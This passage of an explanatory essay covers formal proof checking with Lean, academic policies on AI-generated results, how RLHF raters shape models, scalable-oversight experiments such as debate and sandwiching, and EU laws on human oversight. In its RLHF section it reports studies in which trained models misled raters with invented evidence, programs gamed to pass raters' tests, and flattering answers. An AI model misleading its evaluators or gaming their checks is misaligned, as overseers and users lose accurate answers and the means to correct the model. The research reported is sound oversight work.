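2. A person or an AI model writes the proof. Since *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m* for some *k* and *m*, the proof offers *k* + *m* as the number that makes *a* + *b* even.
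3. Lean expands the proof into very small steps. Authors can write short commands for routine algebra, and Lean fills in the details.
4. A comparatively small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, tests every step against fixed logical rules. Here it confirms that (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) equals (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*). If the author had offered *k* × *m* instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof.
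5. On request, Lean lists the axioms, or basic assumptions, that the proof uses. The list also exposes gaps, because an author can mark a missing step with a placeholder and carry on, and Lean then reports the placeholder as an extra assumption.

If the kernel works properly and the axioms don't contradict one another, a statement that passes follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how badly they explained it. The models that invent court cases can also invent a step in a proof, but the kernel will reject it. Unlike a human referee, who gets tired, the kernel applies the same rules to the last line as to the first.

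Some formal proofs are enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of the theorem with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and experts took months to verify it. *Why read proofs anymore?*, a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines. Reading that proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

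### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean can't check whether the definitions and the statement mean what people think they mean. Suppose somebody mistypes the definition of an even number as *n* = *k* + *k* + *k*. Lean still accepts almost the same proof, and the theorem still has "even" in its name, but it is now about multiples of three.

A failed proof can expose a mistake in the statement of a theorem. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. Without the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so no honest proof of it will pass. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous because they don't cause the proof to fail.

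Anthropic's December 2026 counterexample to the invariant subspace problem illustrates what people have to check. The problem is about Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator moves the points of such a space in a regular way, as a rotation does. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator keeps all its points within it. For example, when ordinary space rotates around a vertical axis, the axis and the horizontal plane through the origin are both invariant.

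Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator (one that never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long, Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, and the Lean version passed the computer's check.

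If the formal statement had left out "infinite-dimensional", the result would have been worthless. A one-dimensional space has no subspaces except the origin and itself, so any operator on it would count as a counterexample, and Lean would have accepted a proof of a few lines. A less obvious mistake would have been to write "Banach space", a more general kind of space in which distances need not come with angles. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, so the proof would have been correct but the result already known.

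In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself looked for such problems. Its auditors rebuilt the proof on a clean system and ran it through three kernels written in different programming languages. They found no placeholders and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. They also traced every term in the formal statement back to its definition, and confirmed that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces and that nobody had weakened its conditions.

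The three kernels protect against a bug in any one of them, but not against a wrong statement, because all three would accept a proof of it. Catching a wrong statement requires tracing its definitions, which takes some understanding of the subject, but much less than following the proof does. Anyone who remembers school algebra can probably learn to read the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, while very few people could follow Wiles's proof. The statement of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to read because it involves NP-hardness, which itself takes a fair amount of formal definition.

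Formal verification can let many specialists evaluate a result that almost nobody could evaluate before, by reducing the part they have to judge. It doesn't help laypeople much, because they would have to take a specialist's word for the definitions.

### Proofs about programs

People can apply the same method to software. The statement describes what a program must or must never do, and the proof covers every input the statement mentions. Trying to prove that the shop's code applies free delivery to all orders of £50 or more would have exposed the mistake that the tests missed.

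Formal verification has long taken too much expert work for most software, but Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, which suggests that AI models could greatly reduce that work.

However, the statement may be much narrower than "this program is secure". Suppose an AI model writes a proof that an image library, which other programs use to open pictures, cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to 10 megabytes. This is useful because attackers often break in through memory errors. But the proof doesn't cover larger files, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of errors, such as turning every picture upside down.

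A company that relies on such a library should therefore read the statement, which will normally be far shorter than the code and the proof. For much everyday programming, writing and checking such a statement would not be worth the effort. The typical pull request in He and colleagues' study was 61 lines long by April 2026, and a precise description of what those lines should do might easily be longer. Often nobody has decided exactly what the code should do. If the company has an AI model write the description as well, a person will still need to read it, and a tired reviewer can approve a description as easily as code.

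### Conferences and hiring committees

Academic theorists now have to decide what to do about authors who submit AI results they don't understand. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, sets out rules for 2027 that STOC's 99-member programme committee adopted as experiments. The committee feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers couldn't answer basic questions about their own work.

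Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Reviewers see who the authors are, and the papers are public from the start. STOC's call for papers adds that all authors must be human and are fully responsible for the contents. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides but require them to give the talk themselves and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This seems inconsistent with the committee's assurance that it is still mainly evaluating the paper.

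The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. In November 2026 STOC's public list had 1,665, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. Some people may have held papers back because of the limit, but it did not keep the total near that of earlier years. For 2027, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one from somebody who has never published at a major conference in the field. That rule deals more directly with STOC's worry about authors who don't know the field's standards, though it is hard on a newcomer who has written two good papers.

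Watching the videos takes less time than reading the proofs. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos run for about 690 hours, or seven hours for each committee member if one member watches each video. The videos also test knowledge that a signature doesn't, since a lawyer can sign a brief without knowing what is in it but would struggle to talk about it for 25 minutes. However, nobody can interrupt a recording, so an author could rehearse a script that an AI model wrote, much like the coaching Goldman warned about.

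Live questions are harder to prepare for. In *How Will We Judge?*, another post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones, and to check more thoroughly than before that the candidate understands them. A committee might ask for a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board. Fortnow thinks these guidelines are reasonable and wonders why it took AI to make departments put quality first.

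He is less confident about other evidence. Once committees judge authors by their statements about AI, authors will word those statements carefully, perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters are less helpful than they were, because AI seems to write many of them. He suggests that an AI system could interview candidates about their own papers, though he suspects departments would be uneasy about this.

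### Whether authors should have to understand what they publish

The case for such a requirement is simplest when a proof has no formal version. If the author can't follow it, it may reach the reviewers unchecked, and they have 1,665 papers to deal with. An author who submits it anyway leaves the checking to people with less time and less credit to gain. For the same reason, a group of geometers tells doctoral researchers to verify all AI-generated results themselves, in guidance that Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 031*.

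A certificate from Lean removes most of that worry, but somebody still has to make the result useful to other people. Moshkovitz and her colleagues did this for the Unique Games proof. Torres also describes a project that Tao announced in October, in which volunteers revise OpenAI's unclear write-ups and complete their citations. Aaronson points out that such work may bring little thanks or credit. For two other long-standing problems, Anthropic instead paid two specialists, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write up its model's idea so that people could follow it. That saves readers a lot of trouble, but it also lets a company choose which mathematicians get to announce a discovery.

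Aaronson would like to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics for as long as possible. One of his reasons is that people who understand new ideas can use them for other things, some of them perhaps practical. Another is that he doesn't want to hand mathematics over to AI yet, because he worries about systems whose aims differ from ours. The first reason depends on people being better than AI at using the ideas, and Fortnow remarks in his post about reading proofs that someone who wants a related theorem could just ask ChatGPT to prove it from the old one.

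On the other side, a true result is true whether or not its author understands it. It would have been absurd to keep the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture secret until somebody could explain its coefficients, because people would have gone on trying to prove something false. Aaronson himself thinks companies may work on open problems, since anyone may. And authors have not always understood everything in their papers, as Hardwig showed with the 99 physicists. A strict requirement that authors understand what they publish would exclude much ordinary collaboration, unless they could meet it collectively.

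Much of the disagreement goes away if a conference separates publishing a result from getting credit for it. Anybody could post a result with a Lean certificate, say a model found it, and admit they can't explain it, so readers would know what they were getting. A job or a place on a conference programme is a different matter, because a department that hires somebody for a proof presumably hopes they can teach it to students and come up with further ideas.

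A proposal by Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra, which Aaronson published on his blog in September, goes further in separating proofs from the people who submit them. They want theory conferences to add a track for short papers that introduce new definitions, questions or theories. Authors could supply Lean certificates instead of proofs, and reviewers would ignore how difficult the proofs were. An author in this track might not understand any of the proofs behind their own paper, but would have to understand the definitions, which Lean can't check.

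## Non-experts whose judgments train and test AI models

The proof checker Lean rejects a false step in a proof no matter how convincing the step looks. Most questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether two medicines are safe together, have no such checker, so developers train models partly on people's opinions of the answers. These raters are often not experts in the subject. They don't relay the answers to anyone, but their judgments affect what the model later tells its users.

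### How raters' choices train a model

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works roughly like this:

1. The developer trains a language model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times.
3. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score.
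4. The developer trains the first model by trial and error to write answers that score highly.

The reward model takes the raters' place in the last step because paying people to judge every practice answer would cost too much. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, a common formula for the prediction is

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time.

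Suppose one answer about the two medicines correctly warns that they are risky for some patients, and the other confidently but wrongly explains why they are safe. A pharmacist would pick the first. Raters who can't tell which is right may go by how the answers read. If 70% of them pick the second, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.85 higher, and training will make the model write more answers like it. This can happen even if nobody intends it and every rater does their best.

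Adding raters would reduce only some of these mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the whole scale. Averaging over many raters removes most of this kind of random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a taste the raters share.

Raters seem to share some preferences. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's rating data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, though this claim rests more on argument than on measurement.

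### Whether training rewards convincing mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with human raters. They trained small models on two tasks and compared how people judged their answers before and after RLHF. In the first task, 35 raters had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

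Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved many more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the chance that a checker rejects a wrong output (*d* in the earlier arithmetic) fell from 59% to 35%. The raters were making an effort. They earned more for correct judgments, used the full three minutes on the stories, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the wrong arguments about stories contradicted themselves less often and contained more believable invented evidence. Some wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote. The model had been rewarded in that task for passing two simple tests, much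 like the ones raters tend to write.

These raters could probably have caught many of the errors with more time, since the people who produced the answer key had no time limit. A company that gives its raters three minutes for such work is more responsible than the raters for the errors they miss.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since questioned the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined its code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which was too little to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have recognized correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language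 model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

Wen's team replied in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had left the story out on purpose because real raters with limited time can't check a long text either. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model in training should lack it too. The original paper had also presented the set-up as ordinary practice.

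The two sets of results are compatible, because feedback improved the model only when the reward model had the evidence. It is less certain how much feedback given without the evidence teaches a model to mislead. When Chandna and colleagues removed the full story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems that learned from the feedback of users rather than paid raters. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common.

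Developers also use people's votes to compare finished models. On the website Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Wen and colleagues point out that these voters are often untrained and may spend about a minute on a comparison. A model that has learned to impress hurried raters would therefore also do well in these comparisons, so they would not reveal the problem.

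### Sandwiching

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Such methods are hard to test when nobody knows the right answers to check the results against. The researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this problem in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

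The design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the model to do a task without help from the experts, who grade the results afterwards. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors would then grade the advice. If a method keeps passing such tests, there is some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can grade.

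Bowman and colleagues' own, simpler experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts, and participants could only chat with the model. Five people answered 100 exam questions, and another five answered 100 questions about stories they had no time to read in full. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided scores. These results cover only eight people, because they exclude one person in each group who did so well unaided that they hardly counted as a non-expert.

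In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less impressive explanation for some of the gain. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't.

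Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and a model is right 70% of the time, both on those 30 and on the rest. If the person copies the model's answers to the other 70 questions, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right. They score nine points higher than the model without evaluating any of its answers. This advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

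To make this strategy less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They asked 192 people four questions each and let them interrogate a chatbot whose answers were right 75% of the time. The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by always copying the chatbot's answers.

In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together by questioning the chatbot in different ways, or both. In another 20, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation.

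### Debate before a judge who doesn't know the answer

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue for opposing answers while a person judges. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. A judge who couldn't have found the flaw in an argument might still recognise it once the opponent points it out. Debate could therefore answer Goldman's doubts about novices who listen to experts argue, provided the opponent can reduce the dispute to a premise the novice can judge.

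In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a story they could not see. Some judges read a three-round debate between two models that could see the story, with software marking which of the models' quotations came from the text. Other judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

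People judged correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. A plausible explanation is that a skilled debater defending a wrong answer faces a skilled opponent attacking it.

But these judges lacked only the story, as a cardiologist might lack a scan, and they could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story.

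Two later studies tested people under harder conditions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

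| Experiment | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (first figure from judges without help) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

A single adviser can talk a judge out of the right answer. In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge ended with the right answer in only 49% of them. However, the researchers made advisers argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and most people's chatbots are right far more often than that. Debate would probably compare less favorably with an adviser that gave its own best answer.

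The gains from debate are also smaller than they first appear. Carro and colleagues' judges chose between two statements, so their 57.6% accuracy was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and most of the gain was a recovery from below-chance accuracy. But when several people watched a debate and voted, with votes weighted by confidence, the group was right 65.3% of the time. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate's advantage over a single adviser was about 15 points among people who accepted the consensus, but only 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, among sceptics.

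Claude Sonnet 4, which Carro and colleagues also used as a judge, picked the right statement about 85% of the time before it read any debate. Someone who simply relayed its answers would have been right far more often than the people who judged debates. Debates didn't reliably help AI judges either. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped to 79%, which could be chance.

Debate is hard to justify as a way of answering questions that a model already gets right. Its purpose is to supervise models whose answers people have no grounds to trust, where copying the model's answer doesn't help. These experiments test that purpose only partly, because the debaters argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. Carro and colleagues cite some evidence from training, a 2026 experiment in which models trained through debate exploited flaws in their scoring less than models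 given ordinary training on AI feedback. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight methods in four games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Splitting one judgment into several

Two other methods are meant to give people questions they can answer. In *critique*, an AI model lists possible flaws in an output, and the person checks each one. Confirming that line 40 of a program divides by zero is usually easier than finding the problem unaided. In *decomposition*, a model or a person breaks a question into smaller ones.

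Recchia and colleagues used an example in which the task is to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Option A is *ca lo mronunsla mi lo ka klaku ku po'o kakne*. Option B is identical except that it has *krixa* in place of *klaku*.

GPT-4 recommended A. Somebody who knows no Lojban can't judge that answer as a whole, but can break it down:

1. Where do the sentences differ? Only in that one word.
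2. What does *klaku* mean? A dictionary says to weep.
3. What does *krixa* mean? A dictionary says to cry out.
4. Which does a person do at a funeral? Weep, so A is better.

None of these steps requires the person to trust GPT-4. The grammar could be wrong, but it would be equally wrong in both sentences, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the sentences had used the same words in a different order, a dictionary would not have been enough.

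Recchia and colleagues gave lists of such questions to half of 106 freelancers. Each freelancer spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 problems online and saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Those with the lists got 73% right and those without got 74%, so neither the lists nor the research made them more accurate than the model. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

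Experts thought that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one question on its list of suggestions would probably have led a non-expert towards the right answer. But often fewer than half of the questions would have, and the freelancers didn't know which. A person who already believes GPT-4's answer may also pick the questions most likely to confirm it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) holds that decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. That condition seems too weak. Suppose people judge a whole argument correctly 70% of the time, and each of its four parts correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will judge all four parts correctly only about 66% of the time. A mistake about one part won't always make the overall verdict wrong, but the parts need to be much easier to judge than the whole. The paper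 also notes that some parts still require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much weight to give an experiment.

The best results so far come from a task that is easy to split into parts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI assistant divided each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and gave a verdict. The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help.

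Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to the unaided raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the raters the assistant's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

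On these difficult sentences, raters who saw only the evidence improved from 71% to 79% accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right and lost no accuracy when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached about 85% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A one-round debate, in which raters saw the case for each verdict, made no difference.

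In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the assistant's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A company might therefore get better judgments by keeping its raters longer, whatever software it gives them.

### When the helper makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that the help also comes from AI. The two debaters are often copies of one model, and the model that writes a critique may have the same gaps as the one that wrote the answer. If both wrongly believe a drug is safe, the critic won't list it as a problem, and the debater assigned to argue that the drug is unsafe may not find the study that proves it. Kim and colleagues' finding that models often make the same mistakes suggests that using a different company's model would only partly solve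 this. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that an AI evaluator may have hidden biases or be exploited by a more powerful model.

Questioning the model doesn't solve the problem either. People who noticed that Recchia and colleagues' chatbot was wrong often did so because it contradicted itself. A model that is consistently wrong, or deliberately deceptive, would give them much less to notice.

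One reply is that the helper doesn't need to be right if it leads people to evidence that doesn't depend on it. The dictionary in the Lojban example is an independent check, even though GPT-4 suggested using it. Khan and colleagues' verified quotations and Jain and colleagues' search results are similar checks. This only partly answers the objection, because the AI still chooses what to show. A debater can quote a story accurately but leave out the sentence that matters, and a rater who sees five genuine web pages may not notice that a relevant one was left out.

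Another response is to use helpers that differ from one another. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. When the judges were different models with different personas, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. When they were all the same model, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, and judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using different personas. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

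People can also supply some of the difference themselves, as Jain and colleagues' raters did on the sentences where the assistant was unsure. But this doesn't protect against the assistant's confident mistakes. The study's figures imply that the assistant was wrong about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and that no person reviewed about 125 of those. Even with the best form of help, roughly three quarters of the remaining errors were confident mistakes by the assistant.

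A developer could look for such errors by having experts mark a random sample of the confident answers, as in sandwiching. That would show how often the AI and its helpers are both wrong, if the experts can recognise the mistakes. In mathematics, formal verification can expose a false proof even when no expert could. To check a long medical plan or an economic forecast, developers may have to wait for the outcome, and by then people will have acted on the advice.

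## Laws that require a human overseer, and who gets the blame

Lawmakers who worry about AI's mistakes often require a person to oversee it. The best-known such law is the European Union's AI Act. Its oversight rules cover *high-risk* systems, including many that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan. The rules divide the duties between the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

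### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about how providers design and supply a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
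- override, reverse or disregard its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

An overseer could do all five without being able to tell whether a particular output is right. For example, a bank employee who oversees credit scores may know that about 5% of them are badly wrong, and that a score of 0.2 means an estimated 20% chance that the applicant will not repay. The employee still can't tell from these facts whether a particular applicant's score is badly wrong, and so can override it but has no grounds for doing so.

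The Act's provision on automation bias is also fairly weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that it requires providers to enable *awareness* of the bias, but Skitka's experiment with trained students showed that awareness helps only somewhat.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify what overseers must be competent to do. If they must be able to judge every output, nobody could lawfully oversee a system that a hospital bought because it detects tumours no doctor can see. But almost anyone would qualify after a short course if overseers only have to be able to work the controls.

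Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This is closer to an independent check, because a person can compare two photographs without trusting the system. But EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities, who are probably among the main users, if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

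None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. National Law Review reports that the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and that their original date was 2 August 2026.

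### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

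The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidance that a company can't get around the word "solely" by having an employee give token approval to whatever the computer produces. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. It was less clear how the rule applied when one company calculated a score and another formally made the decision.

This was the issue in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information, and that its partners made the decisions.

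The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that a "decision" can include a calculated score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The effect on the woman was significant because banks drew strongly on the scores and almost always refused applicants with low ones. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies.

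The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it. The ruling makes SCHUFA, which has the information, responsible for the explanation and treats the bank as more or less relaying the result.

However, it is hard to tell how strongly a bank draws on a score from how often the bank follows it. Suppose a score points to the right decision for 97% of applicants. A bank that investigates every application well and a bank that investigates none will both follow the score almost every time. A bank that told its staff to overrule the score for a random 20% of applicants would seem less dependent on it but would make worse decisions. The court did not have to address this difficulty because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, it relied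 on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

The ruling may matter well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the city's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because organisations often use both to prepare decisions. If an employer almost always rejects the applicants whom an AI system ranks lowest, the ranking might count as the decision, even if a person signs the rejection letters.

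Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels and opposes the proposal. A draft by the member states in March appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the EU institutions come next. The current rule stands until those negotiations finish.

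### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that they can't. They follow wrong advice, override right advice, and often do no better when they get an explanation.
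3. The policies therefore give the public little protection from faulty algorithms.
4. But they make the algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt ones that are faulty or controversial.
5. When an algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green would rather have institutions oversee algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight will work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

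The second step is too broad a claim about people in general, since participants in the 1993 experiments on complacency monitored well when monitoring was their only task. It is more convincing for caseworkers in a welfare office, who have many other tasks and may know nothing about a claimant beyond the data the algorithm used.

The fourth step depends on what an agency would have done without the policy. If it would have abandoned a controversial fraud detector, a policy that let it keep the detector by adding a caseworker did harm. If it would have run the detector with no caseworker at all, even a poor check may be an improvement. A survey of policies can't show which case is more common.

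The fifth step describes a real temptation, but lawmakers can address it by requiring an overseer and still making the agency liable for the overseer's mistakes.

### Whether oversight can be made to work

Some researchers accept much of Green's criticism but think oversight can work under the right conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. In their framework, overseers need relevant information and must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible way to address the problem. These conditions resemble the ones Seifert and Hutchins found on ships.

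Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer deal with single outputs, those in the systemic layer look at many outputs and can have the system redesigned, and those in the compliance layer enforce rules and contracts. This partly answers Green, because somebody may be able to judge a system even if the person who approves its outputs can't. For example, a caseworker may not know whether one claimant's fraud score of 0.8 is right, but a statistician with the results of past investigations can check whether about 80% of the claimants with that score had committed fraud.

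The statistician's check comes too late for people the system has already harmed. It also requires the office to investigate some claimants with low scores, because otherwise nobody will discover the frauds the system misses.

The researchers applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down everyone's role showed that responsibility could get lost between two official overseers. The researchers did not test whether overseers catch more errors when an organisation uses the template.

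One could measure that by testing overseers with known errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, urges governments to test whether users can detect a model's failures after repeated exposure to it. In his own research, giving people direct answers was associated with growing reliance on the system, which made them worse at spotting even obvious errors, a decline that a test on an employee's first day would not detect.

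Suppose an agency plants 30 errors among a caseworker's files over several months and the caseworker catches 18. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. The agency would also need to count how many correct outputs the caseworker rejects. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence, so testing fits his proposal at least as well as it answers his criticism.

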